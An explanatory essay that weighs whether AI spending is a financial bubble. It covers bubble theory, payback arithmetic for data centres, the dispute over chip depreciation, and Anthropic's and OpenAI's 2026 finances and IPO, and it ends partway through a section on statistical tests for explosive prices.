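# Is AI a Bubble, and What Would a Crash Do to Smaller AI Applications?

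## What a bubble is and how AI is paid for

"AI bubble" is what critics, and some of the industry's own leaders, call the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) that followed the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Companies are buying chips and building data centres on a scale with few precedents. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that puts AI-related capital expenditure at about $765 billion for 2026. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, buildings and power supply. Share prices rose along with the spending. Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, said in August 2025 that he believed there was a bubble, while analysts at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley have argued that real profits support the prices. The dispute grew sharper in November 2026, when a fall in AI shares pulled the main American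 share index 10% below its record.

### Price, fundamental value and the bubble part

Economists divide the price of an asset into two parts:

P = F + B

F is the fundamental value, which is what all the cash the asset will bring its owner is worth today. Cash that arrives later is worth less, so an investor who wants a 10% annual return will pay $100 today for $110 due next year. B, the bubble part, is whatever buyers pay above F because they expect to sell to someone else at a higher price. A bubble is a period in which this expectation keeps prices well above F.

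B has to keep growing to survive. The fundamental part of a share rewards its owner through the company's earnings, but the bubble part never pays out anything, so the owner's whole return on it must come from a rise in its price. At a required return of 10%, $100 of B must become $110 after one year and about $259 after ten. In symbols, with r for the required return and E for the average over possible outcomes:

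B today = E[B next year] / (1 + r)

The risk of a crash means a bubble must grow faster. If buyers see a one-in-five chance each year that B will vanish, it must grow by 37.5% in every year that it survives, because 0.8 × $137.50 gives the $110 they require. A bubble therefore cannot level off, because buyers have no reason to own B once they expect it to hold steady. Buyers in this account need not be foolish, since each may judge the odds correctly. Other theories that Wang and Chen review put more weight on mood and on the difficulty of betting against a rising share, which leaves optimists to set the price.

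Proving that B exists is harder, because investors can observe only P. Estimating F requires forecasting earnings many years ahead and choosing a rate at which to discount them. The economist Eugene Fama calls this a joint test, because a price that looks too high may mean that either the market or the forecast is wrong. For example, PitchBook (2026), a firm that tracks private companies, calculated that a $965 billion valuation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires the company to take in $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and to keep 40% to 50% of it after the direct costs of the service. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so annual revenue would have to reach five to nearly seven times that level. An investor who expects that growth would find no bubble at $965 billion, while one who expects half of it would find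 a large bubble, even if both read the same accounts correctly.

Statisticians have tried to avoid this problem by testing prices alone for explosive growth. These tests can date a run-up in prices, but earnings in a young industry may also grow explosively, and the tests cannot distinguish a bubble from a run-up that earnings justify. Wang and Chen propose combining several kinds of evidence and judging each part of the industry separately. They reviewed the evidence up to May 2026 and concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it.

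Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, two economists who studied financial crises, saw borrowing as central to bubbles. In their account, a genuinely new development creates opportunities for profit, and lenders finance the expansion. Rising prices then make borrowers look safer, which encourages more lending, until some borrowers can repay only by borrowing again or selling at a higher price. When lending slows, those borrowers have to sell, prices fall, and lenders pull back further. When people buy overpriced shares with their own savings, they bear the losses themselves, but losses on borrowed money spread to the lender and to everyone relying on the next loan.

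### One dollar through the supply chain

A doctor might pay one dollar towards a subscription to an app that turns dictation into medical notes. The app's maker usually rents its model from an AI lab, a company that trains the most advanced models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It pays for each token, a fragment of a word that labs use to measure usage. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions. If the app charges a flat fee, its income from the doctor stays the same while its costs rise with every dictation, and a heavy user can cost more than the dollar. Wang and Chen list application firms with thin profits among those whose valuations look most like a bubble, because customers can easily leave a product that adds little to someone else's model. Many of these firms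 rely on venture capital, money from investors who buy stakes in young companies. Few publish accounts, so estimates of how much of the dollar they pass on are largely guesswork.

Much better data are available for the lab, because Anthropic had to disclose its finances in autumn 2026 before selling shares to the public. Computing took 58 cents of every dollar of its third-quarter revenue, up from about 48 cents in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese financial press. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, roughly three cents per dollar of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts, and had booked $2.0 billion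 of charges for a donation-matching scheme. Without the donation charges and pay in shares, Anthropic made an operating profit of 15% of revenue, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI, by contrast, took in $10 billion in the same quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It therefore spent about $2.09 for each dollar it earned, and investors covered the difference. The two labs' sales are not exactly comparable, because Anthropic counts everything that cloud partners sell on its behalf while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, but the gap in losses is too wide for this to explain. OpenAI's losses also mean that the maker of the dictation app can buy tokens from a supplier whose prices do not yet cover its costs.

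Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that the company's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026. Its exposure comes from its commitments to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the part due within twelve months at $70 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Tully found that about 70% of the largest deals, by value, are take-or-pay contracts, under which Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity.

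The lab's 58 cents go mostly to cloud companies, which run data centres and rent out the computers in them. The largest, called hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Together they earn large profits, mostly from businesses older than the AI boom, and for years they paid for new data centres with their own cash. By 2026 they were also selling bonds on a large scale. Wang and Chen consider some of the building defensive, because a cloud company that didn't build could lose its customers to a rival. It may therefore build even where the new capacity will earn little. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. They have no older business to fund this, so they need lenders from the start.

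Here the doctor's dollar joins a much larger flow of money in the same direction. A cloud company has to buy chips before it can rent them out, so the chip maker gets its money years before the subscriptions meant to cover the purchase come in. Savings or loans fill the gap. Much of the case for a bubble rests on the payback question of whether the rent will ever cover the cost of the chips.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, makes the clearest profit in the chain. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it earned $65.3 billion in net income on $115.8 billion of revenue, or 56 cents per dollar. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data centre. At Nvidia's margin, it would make about 45 cents of profit on every dollar spent on a new data centre if it supplied all the equipment. The real share is lower because other companies supply some of it.

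Nvidia needs no outside money, but many of its customers do. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's digest of the company's filing. The other $47.5 billion of data-centre sales came from a group that includes both neoclouds and ordinary industrial firms. Sales to that group nearly tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers grew by about 70%. Wang and Chen add that customers may order twice what they need during a shortage, which inflates a chip maker's revenue until supply returns to normal.

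The lenders at the end of the chain are banks, bond buyers and private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. They earn interest as long as their borrowers pay, but never more than that, and they can lose the whole loan. Much of their collateral is chips that lose value quickly and rental contracts with labs, and Wang and Chen warn of loans that outlast the useful life of the data centres they fund. The labs also depend on these lenders. 吕 reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a partner finding finance. Anthropic has warned investors that tighter credit could make its computing capacity late, smaller or more expensive. If lenders refuse to lend, the doctor could face a higher price.

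### Three claims in one word

People who call AI a bubble may mean that share prices are too high, that companies are building too much, or that the technology is about to stop improving. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose Anthropic takes in $200 billion in 2030, about three times its present pace, while its models are still improving and every data centre is busy. Investors who valued the company at $965 billion would still have overpaid, because it needed at least $345 billion of revenue to justify that price.

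Suppose engineers learn to get the same answers from a third of the chips, and demand takes years to catch up. The technology has improved, but data centres are half empty and some of their owners cannot repay their loans. Share prices could still be right if investors had allowed for the unused capacity.

A stall in AI progress need not hurt investors. Airliners cruise no faster than they did in the 1960s, yet airlines still buy and fill them. If AI models stopped improving tomorrow, they could still turn dictation into notes. In October 2026 customers wanted more computing power than suppliers could provide, and ordinary use of today's models might keep the data centres full. If they did stay full, shares whose prices assumed only that use would hold their value.

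### What counts as a burst, and as a smaller application

A burst, or correction, is both a sharp fall in the prices of AI companies and a cut in new investment and lending to them. Stock-market reporters use "correction" for any fall of 10% from a peak. In January 2025 Nvidia lost 17% of its value, about $600 billion, in a single day after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched much costlier models. That was not a burst, because spending continued and the shares recovered. Prices fell sharply enough in November 2026 to meet the definition, but it is less clear whether investment did. In mid-November Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for its next quarter, which is growth even after allowing for an extra week in the period.

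A smaller AI application is a product for a particular use, usually built on someone else's model or on a small model of its maker's own. "Smaller" describes the scope of the product, so a very large company can make one. Examples include the dictation app, live captions for deaf people, a camera that spots faults on a production line, and a hearing aid that picks speech out of background noise. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude don't count as smaller applications.

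These products depend on the supply chain to very different degrees. The dictation app sends every request to a lab, so each answer depends on the whole chain. Another developer might download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and put it on a rented server. That developer needs a cloud company but pays no lab. The hearing aid runs a small model on its own chip, so inference (running a trained model to get an answer) costs the manufacturer nothing after the sale.

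## The case that AI investment is a bubble

Critics of the AI boom disagree about how useful the technology is, but they agree that companies are spending far more on it than customers will pay back. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the industry's finances, considers generative AI's effect on the economy dubious. David Cahn, who invests in AI start-ups as a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes the fundamentals behind AI as stronger than ever in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026). But he thinks AI shares fell in the autumn because investors had realised that spending on data centres was unsustainable. The economist Dean Baker welcomed the fall because he thinks a bubble does more damage the longer it lasts.

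### What companies spend and what they earn

Estimates of hyperscaler spending for 2026 rose during the year. In the spring, Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* put planned capital expenditure at $690 billion. By July, according to Cahn's *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), most forecasts were near $750 billion, close to the $765 billion in the Goldman Sachs model. The companies' accounts that month showed signs of strain. Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow turned negative, as the business newsletter Arpu reported, while Microsoft's stayed positive. Microsoft forecast capital expenditure of $175 billion, a figure lowered by an accounting change.

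The clearest signs for 2027 come from suppliers and contracts. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year that starts in February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). It also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia issued both figures in November, after AI shares had begun to fall. Goldman Sachs expects about $7.6 trillion of capital expenditure between 2026 and 2031. If $765 billion of that is spent in 2026, spending must average nearly $1.4 trillion a year over the next five years.

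Revenue is also growing quickly, but from a much lower base. Dubach roughly estimates that AI brought in $40 billion to $60 billion in 2025, against $300 billion of AI capital expenditure, or about 15 cents for each dollar spent. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $108 billion a year, or 14 cents for each dollar of Goldman's 2026 total. Other companies' AI sales would raise that ratio somewhat, but revenue has still done little more than keep pace with spending.

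Zitron (2026), in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, accuses the hyperscalers of spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring in tens of billions. His best example is Microsoft, which in the year to June 2026 spent about $115 billion on capital expenditure, most of it for AI computing, and had around $34 billion in AI revenue. OpenAI paid $24.1 billion of that, so all the other AI customers brought in about $10 billion. Microsoft does not publish its AI revenue, and Zitron takes these figures from Bloomberg.

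Such a gap does not prove that the spending is a mistake. A chip bought this year will earn money for several years, so a year's spending will exceed that year's revenue in any fast expansion, even a sound one. Zitron also denies that AI revenue is accelerating dramatically, but his own figures show Microsoft's income from OpenAI rising from an average of $6 billion a quarter to about $10 billion in the quarter ending September 2026.

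His argument is stronger on where the money comes from. On these figures, OpenAI's bill from Microsoft alone was as large as its entire revenue that quarter, about $10 billion. At that quarter's pace, its adjusted operating loss would be about $44 billion a year, although that measure only approximates its cash burn. An earlier newsletter essay, *Infinite Demand vs. Capital Velocity*, reported projections that OpenAI would burn cash until 2029 or 2030. OpenAI's revenue was then running at $20 billion a year. It has since doubled, and the company still makes heavy losses.

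OpenAI has also promised to spend far more than it earns. Zitron cites reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI accounts for more than $718 billion of the future revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have under contract, about 18 times OpenAI's current annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for over $1 trillion of contracted revenue at those three companies and Google. The four companies are therefore building for two customers, and OpenAI cannot pay without new money from investors.

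### Cahn's payback sum

In September 2023 Cahn asked how much customers would have to spend on AI products for the chips behind them to pay off. His method needs one published number, Nvidia's sales to data centres:

Revenue needed = Nvidia's annual data-centre sales × 2 × 2

Cahn doubles Nvidia's sales because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre, and energy, buildings and backup generators make up the rest. He doubles the result again because a company that sells AI products needs a gross margin of about 50%, so it must charge customers twice what it pays for computing to cover its other costs and make a profit.

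Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026 were $107.6 billion, or $430 billion a year. Doubling that for the rest of the data centre gives $861 billion, and doubling again for the margin gives about $1.7 trillion. Cahn starts from Nvidia's forecast for the coming fourth quarter, which would give about $1.8 trillion after adjusting for that quarter's extra week.

Cahn's figure is the revenue that one year's chip purchases must bring in over the chips' whole working life. Dubach and others have described it as revenue needed every year, which is a much harder target. The two are the same only if companies keep buying as many chips every year, because each year's revenue must then cover a full year's purchases.

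Cahn has repeated the exercise about once a year. The middle column below is his answer divided by four, except that he gave the 2023 figure himself and the figure in the last row comes from Nvidia's accounts.

| Date | Nvidia's data-centre sales, per year | Lifetime revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $840 billion |
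| July 2026 | $375 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $430 billion | $1.7 trillion |

Adding up his own four answers, Cahn arrives at roughly $3 trillion for everything built since ChatGPT appeared.

Cahn's early forecasts have a mixed record. *AI's $200B Question* warned in 2023 that companies were building too much capacity, and *AI's $600B Question*, published by Sequoia in June 2024, described the chip shortage as over. By autumn 2026 chips were scarce again. OpenAI's revenue was about $1 billion a year when he began. The two big labs now take in around a hundred times that, while the revenue needed has grown less than ninefold. But the shortfall has grown from about $200 billion to about $1.6 trillion. In July Cahn acknowledged that AI coding tools had opened a clearer path to earning back the cost of data centres, and wrote that Anthropic's growth deserved awe.

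Both doublings are rough. When readers challenged the doubling for the rest of the data centre, Cahn replied that Nvidia had used the same ratio in a presentation to analysts in October 2023. Tully estimates that equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's cost. If Nvidia supplied all that equipment, each dollar of its sales would imply only $1.25 of construction costs, and the final figure would fall to about $1.1 trillion. But other firms supply some of the equipment, and construction costs leave out the electricity that Cahn includes.

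Cahn now thinks his method gives too low an answer, because memory prices have soared and Nvidia's sales do not include the chips that Google and others design for themselves. He also checks his result by doubling the $750 billion that forecasters expect hyperscalers to spend, which again gives $1.5 trillion. The two results match partly by luck, because hyperscalers buy only 56% of Nvidia's data-centre products and the $750 billion leaves out the neoclouds and industrial firms that buy the rest. Counting those buyers' data centres on Cahn's own assumptions would push the answer above $2 trillion.

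In the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was between 1.7 and 2.1 times its computing bill, close to the factor of two that Cahn allows for profit margins. 鲍, in *AI泡沫破了吗？*, reports a much higher figure from an October podcast discussion among investors, an adjusted gross margin of 85%. That margin must leave out most of Anthropic's computing, presumably the part that trains new models, and someone has to pay for those chips too.

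Anthropic's computing bill already includes its cloud suppliers' profit, whereas Cahn starts from what the data centre costs to build and run. In 2023 he acknowledged that he had allowed no margin for the cloud company. By 2026 he was using the same doubling to cover both the cloud company and the AI company, which leaves little room for two margins. If the cloud company kept 30% of its revenue and the AI company kept half of its own, the multiplier would be nearly 2.9 rather than 2, and customers would have to pay about $2.5 trillion. An app maker between the AI company and the customer would need a margin on top of that.

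Some chips also earn money that nobody records as AI revenue. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that Meta rents no computing to outsiders and uses AI chips to choose which advertisements people see. Those chips earn their return through advertising sales. Cahn's estimate includes the cost of such chips, so comparing it with sales of AI products alone overstates the gap. Some corrections raise his estimate and others lower it, leaving a plausible range of roughly $1 trillion to $2.5 trillion for a single year of purchases.

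### How long the chips last

Cahn's sum has no deadline. The owner of a chip has one, because newer chips will eventually do the same work for less and the old one will stop being worth running. The yearly earnings A that an investment C needs in order to return r a year over a life of n years are:

A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At a required return of 10%, $100 billion of chips must earn about $23 billion a year after electricity and upkeep if they last six years, or about $40 billion a year if they last three. The total is lower over three years, at $121 billion against $138 billion, but the owner needs it in half the time. For the $430 billion of products that Nvidia now sells to data centres in a year, the requirement is about $99 billion a year over six years or $173 billion over three. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so they can pay back more slowly.

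A glut would make this worse. Cahn argued in 2024 that computing was turning into a commodity, sold by the hour by many interchangeable suppliers. Once a company has bought its chips, it does better to rent them out at any price above the running cost than to leave them idle. In an oversupplied market, competition can therefore push rents down towards the cost of electricity, leaving nothing to repay the purchase. Cahn compares this with airlines, which often sell seats for little more than it costs to fly them.

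The neocloud CoreWeave's finances are some evidence against a bubble. According to 鲍, the investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said on the October podcast that CoreWeave reports earning back the cost of its equipment in two and a half years, while its typical contract runs for five. If the customer keeps paying, earning back 40% of the cost each year would give an investor a 10% return after about three years, with two years left on the contract.

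### The quarrel over depreciation

Chip lifetimes also affect reported profit, because companies depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it. In Rajgopal's example, a $40,000 chip with a four-year life adds $10,000 a year to expenses, and assuming an eight-year life cuts that to $5,000. Reported profit goes up, although the company hasn't earned or saved any more money.

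Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accuses the big technology companies of overstating how long their chips will last. He has called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", and estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argues that Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and that each release shortens the useful life of earlier chips. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Alphabet have moved some types of server to lives of four to six years.

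Companies reply that old chips are still busy. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, said in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". Both companies have an interest in long chip lives, so rental prices are better evidence of how useful old chips still are.

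Those prices have mostly gone against Burry. Nvidia launched the H100 chip in September 2022. Four years later it rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month before, according to figures from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Price measures vary. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 in mid-October, while the typical advertised rate was $3.53. At the lower price, a chip rented out around the clock brings in about $24,000 a year before power, buildings and other costs. An owner who paid $40,000 for the chip would need about $16,000 a year after those costs to earn 10% a year over three years.

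Rents for the H100 and its successor, the H200, were still rising in the last week of November, after AI shares had tumbled, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One likely reason is demand for open-weight models, which older chips can run cheaply. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) estimated that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. However, Ornn sells data on chip prices and has a stake in an active rental market.

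High rents during a shortage are weak evidence of rents after it. Customers pay extra for old chips while new ones are scarce, but once new chips are plentiful, nobody pays more for an old chip than it would cost to get the same work from a new one. Duprey suggests that Nvidia's latest generation, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips. Kress expects supply to stay tight at least until January 2028. By then, chips from 2022 and 2023 would have served most of a six-year life, but the far larger number that companies bought in 2026 would be only about two years old, with most of their cost still to earn back.

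Rajgopal adds that the fact that a chip still works does not show that its accounting is right or that it earns a good return. A company may depreciate its chips correctly and still earn less on them than its investors could have made elsewhere. It may also have to buy new chips constantly to keep up with rivals, even if the old ones run well. If Burry is right, reported earnings are too high, and share prices based on them perhaps are too. But depreciation schedules do not change how much cash the chips bring in, which determines whether they pay for themselves.

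### What the sceptics assume about growth

The sceptics' case depends on how fast they expect revenue to grow. If companies kept spending at the present rate and Cahn's multipliers were right, customers would eventually have to pay about $1.7 trillion a year, roughly 16 times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the labs' revenue doubled every year, it would reach that level in four years. At 50% growth a year, it would take nearly seven, longer than the six years that the companies' accounts allow at most for the life of their equipment. On Goldman's path, with spending of nearly $1.4 trillion a year, the revenue needed would rise to about $2.7 trillion. Sales by other companies, and savings inside firms such as Meta, would close part of the gap.

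In 2025, Cahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that only artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, could justify the data centres that companies were then proposing for the coming decade. He also expected disappointment because he thought AI progress had tapered off. Progress continued, and in November 2026 he listed chip design, circuit boards and battery research among the tasks that AI had recently become good at. His case now rests on the size and timing of the spending. It holds only if revenue falls well short of doubling every year for the next several years, even though the technology keeps improving.

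### Why Baker wants an early burst

Baker (2026) starts his argument in *The AI Bubble* with other ways the money could have been spent. He compares the boom to dogmatic central planners pouring huge sums into antiquated factories, except that irrational investors now misdirect the money. Cahn describes a similar distortion inside the industry, where some investors would fund only AI infrastructure and not applications, although data centres need applications to bring in paying customers.

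Baker expects the losses to reach people who never chose to bet on AI. Americans with retirement savings in index funds automatically own shares in AI companies. Pension funds hold the same shares, and some insurers that sell annuities, which pay a regular income in retirement, have bought the shares and AI-related debt. He adds that a recession would hurt everyone. He also argues that the damage grows with the bubble, so a burst in late 2026 would be more harmful than one a year earlier and less harmful than one a year later.

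Baker's argument depends on there being a bubble, but he does not need to predict when it will end. If revenue kept doubling, an early crash would cancel data centres that customers were about to fill. If revenue fell short, each further year of building at the 2026 pace would add about $750 billion of assets that could not pay for themselves. Baker had thought that a crash might do the hyperscalers little harm, since cancelling their building plans would probably be good for them. After Alphabet lost 10.3% of its value in a week, he conceded that the fall undermined this view.

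## The case that the spending is justified

The companies building new data centres expect customers to fill them, and if that happens soon, an early burst of the bubble would be a mistake. They argue that customers want more computing than suppliers can provide, and that AI revenue is growing faster than revenue did at any earlier company of comparable size. They add that the biggest spenders can afford the investment, and that building too little would cost them more than building too much.

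Many of the people who make this case gain from it. Nvidia and the cloud companies sell the computing power. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, whose analysts argue that real profits support AI share prices, also led the sale of Anthropic's shares to the public in November. Jerome Powell, who had nothing to sell, said in October 2025, when he was head of the US central bank, that AI's leaders had earnings, unlike many dot-com companies.

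### A shortage of computing

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had sought more computing than cloud companies were willing to supply. Its costly short-notice rentals in the third quarter of 2026 fit that account, since companies do not pay extra for something in oversupply. Rising rents for four-year-old chips also point to a real shortage.

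But customers might buy less computing if they had to pay its full cost. OpenAI spends about two dollars for each dollar it earns, so investors subsidise its customers, some of whom might leave if prices doubled. Anthropic's customers come much closer to covering its costs, so its accounts are better evidence of what people will pay for AI.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023. Later figures come from its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, as reported by Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* and, for the third quarter, by Rijo. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business.

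| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Google had revenue of about $440 million in 2002 and took twelve years to reach $66 billion. Anthropic went from slightly less than $440 million in 2024 to an annual pace of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the growth came from existing customers. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which on the usual definition means that customers who were already paying a year earlier now pay about nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 in the year to September, including over half of the Fortune 500.

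However, revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) quotes the company's warning: "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates".

Anthropic's net loss is far larger than its operating loss. The net loss was about $42 billion in 2025 and $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than all the revenue the company has ever had. Most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

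Suppose a start-up is worth $10,000, and an investor lends it $100 through a note that will convert into 1% of the company. If the company's value rises to $50,000, the note is worth $500. Until the note converts, accountants treat it as a debt, so the company must record a $400 loss even though it has paid out no money. The more investors think the company is worth, the bigger the loss it reports. The loss does reflect a real cost, but it falls on the other owners, who give up shares worth $500 for the $100 the company received.

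Such charges made up about $34 billion of the 2025 loss, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), and $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion lost in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in that half-year, though the company attributes part of this to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers.

### The share sale

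Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. Two days later it sold about 980 million at $83 and raised roughly $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The shares opened at $111.50 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

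Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion at the close, while CBS News valued it at more than $2 trillion at the day's peak of $114.99 a share. The two figures imply different numbers of shares, about 13.4 billion and at least 17.4 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and other holders can still claim. Using that count, the company would be worth about $1.7 trillion at the close.

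Buyers wanted these shares on a day when the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows over worries about AI. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that David Lebovitz, a strategist at JPMorgan, which helped to sell the shares, told the news site Axios in October that markets were beginning to distinguish between AI companies. In the same month, the Australian data-centre company Firmus pulled back from a planned share sale. Selective buyers are a sign of a healthy market, but a successful sale shows only what investors will pay, and investors also pay high prices in bubbles.

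To justify its first-day value of $1.3 trillion, Anthropic would need revenue of roughly $465 billion to $605 billion in 2030, or seven to nine times its present pace. This range scales up PitchBook's revenue requirement, which assumed a value of $965 billion. Anthropic would have to grow by 60% to 75% a year for four years. That is much slower than its growth so far, but few companies of any size have kept up such a rate for so long.

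### How many doublings

At one doubling a year, the labs' combined revenue of about $108 billion would reach Cahn's $1.7 trillion in four years. Changing the target T, in billions of dollars, alters the number of doublings n only a little:

n = log₂(T / 108)

If revenue doubles every year, it would reach $1 trillion in 3.2 years and $2.5 trillion in 4.5, so the dispute over Cahn's multipliers changes the timeline by about 16 months. The growth rate matters much more. At 30% a year, revenue would take more than ten years to reach $1.7 trillion, and today's chips would be long out of use by then.

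Supporters can point out that growth has recently been much faster than one doubling a year. OpenAI took in roughly $5.7 billion in the first quarter, according to a figure from The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic took in $10.4 billion that quarter and about $27 billion two quarters later, 2.6 times as much. Growth could slow sharply and still be enough. If combined revenue grew by 150% in the next year, then by 100%, 70%, 50% and 30% in the following four, it would reach about $1.8 trillion a year.

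A billion people paying $20 a month would bring in $240 billion a year, about a seventh of the target. Firms and governments would have to pay the remaining $1.46 trillion or so. Spread across 100,000 large organisations, that is nearly $15 million each, whereas only about 250 of Anthropic's customers now spend more than $10 million a year. The $1.46 trillion is also the cost of employing about 15 million people at $100,000 each, and AI would have to save or earn its customers at least that much every year. Sales by other AI companies would reduce the revenue the two labs need, but customers would still pay the same total.

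### Valuations compared with 2000

The price-to-earnings ratio, a company's market value divided by its annual profit, is the usual way to compare share prices across periods. In March 2000 investors valued Cisco, which made equipment that carried internet traffic, at about $555 billion. It earned $2.7 billion in the financial year ending that July, so its ratio was about 200.

Nvidia occupies a similar place in the AI boom and now earns about $261 billion a year. In October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion, which is only 19 times its present annual profit, and $10 trillion would be 38 times. Nvidia also keeps 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, while Cisco kept 14. Its leading customers, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, together earned more than $350 billion in their 2025 financial years. Even a large mistake is therefore unlikely to bankrupt them, though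 their profits don't show that their investments are sound.

A low price-to-earnings ratio is reassuring only if the profit lasts. Shares in industries with large swings in demand often look cheapest just before profits fall. Nvidia's profit comes from its customers' capital expenditure, which they can cut much faster than households can cut spending on food or electricity. If orders halved and Nvidia's profit fell by two-thirds, a market value of $5 trillion would be 57 times earnings.

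Anthropic has no earnings to compare, so investors compare its value with its sales. At $1.3 trillion, it was worth about 19 times its annual revenue, compared with 29 times for Cisco at its peak. Anthropic's sales were also 12 times as high as a year before, while Cisco's were growing by about 55% a year at its peak, but Cisco was already making a profit.

Lenders were more cautious than shareholders. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, wrote in *Financing the AI boom* that share prices had run far ahead of pricing in debt markets, though they judged the risks to the financial system moderate. The two markets may be consistent, because a shareholder can profit from a small chance of enormous success, while a lender earns only interest and cares mainly about the chance of failure. But a similar gap would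 also appear if shareholders were too hopeful.

### What price tests can show

The most common tests for explosive prices use an equation like this one:

change in y = α + β × (last period's y) + random noise

Here y may be a price, or a price divided by dividends or earnings. If β is zero, the size of the next change does not depend on the current level. If β is positive, the series is explosive, because each rise makes the next one larger. Suppose β is 0.05 a month, α is zero and a company's price-to-earnings ratio starts at 20. Ignoring noise, the ratio rises by 1 in the first month and by 1.7 in the twelfth, and reaches 36 after a year.

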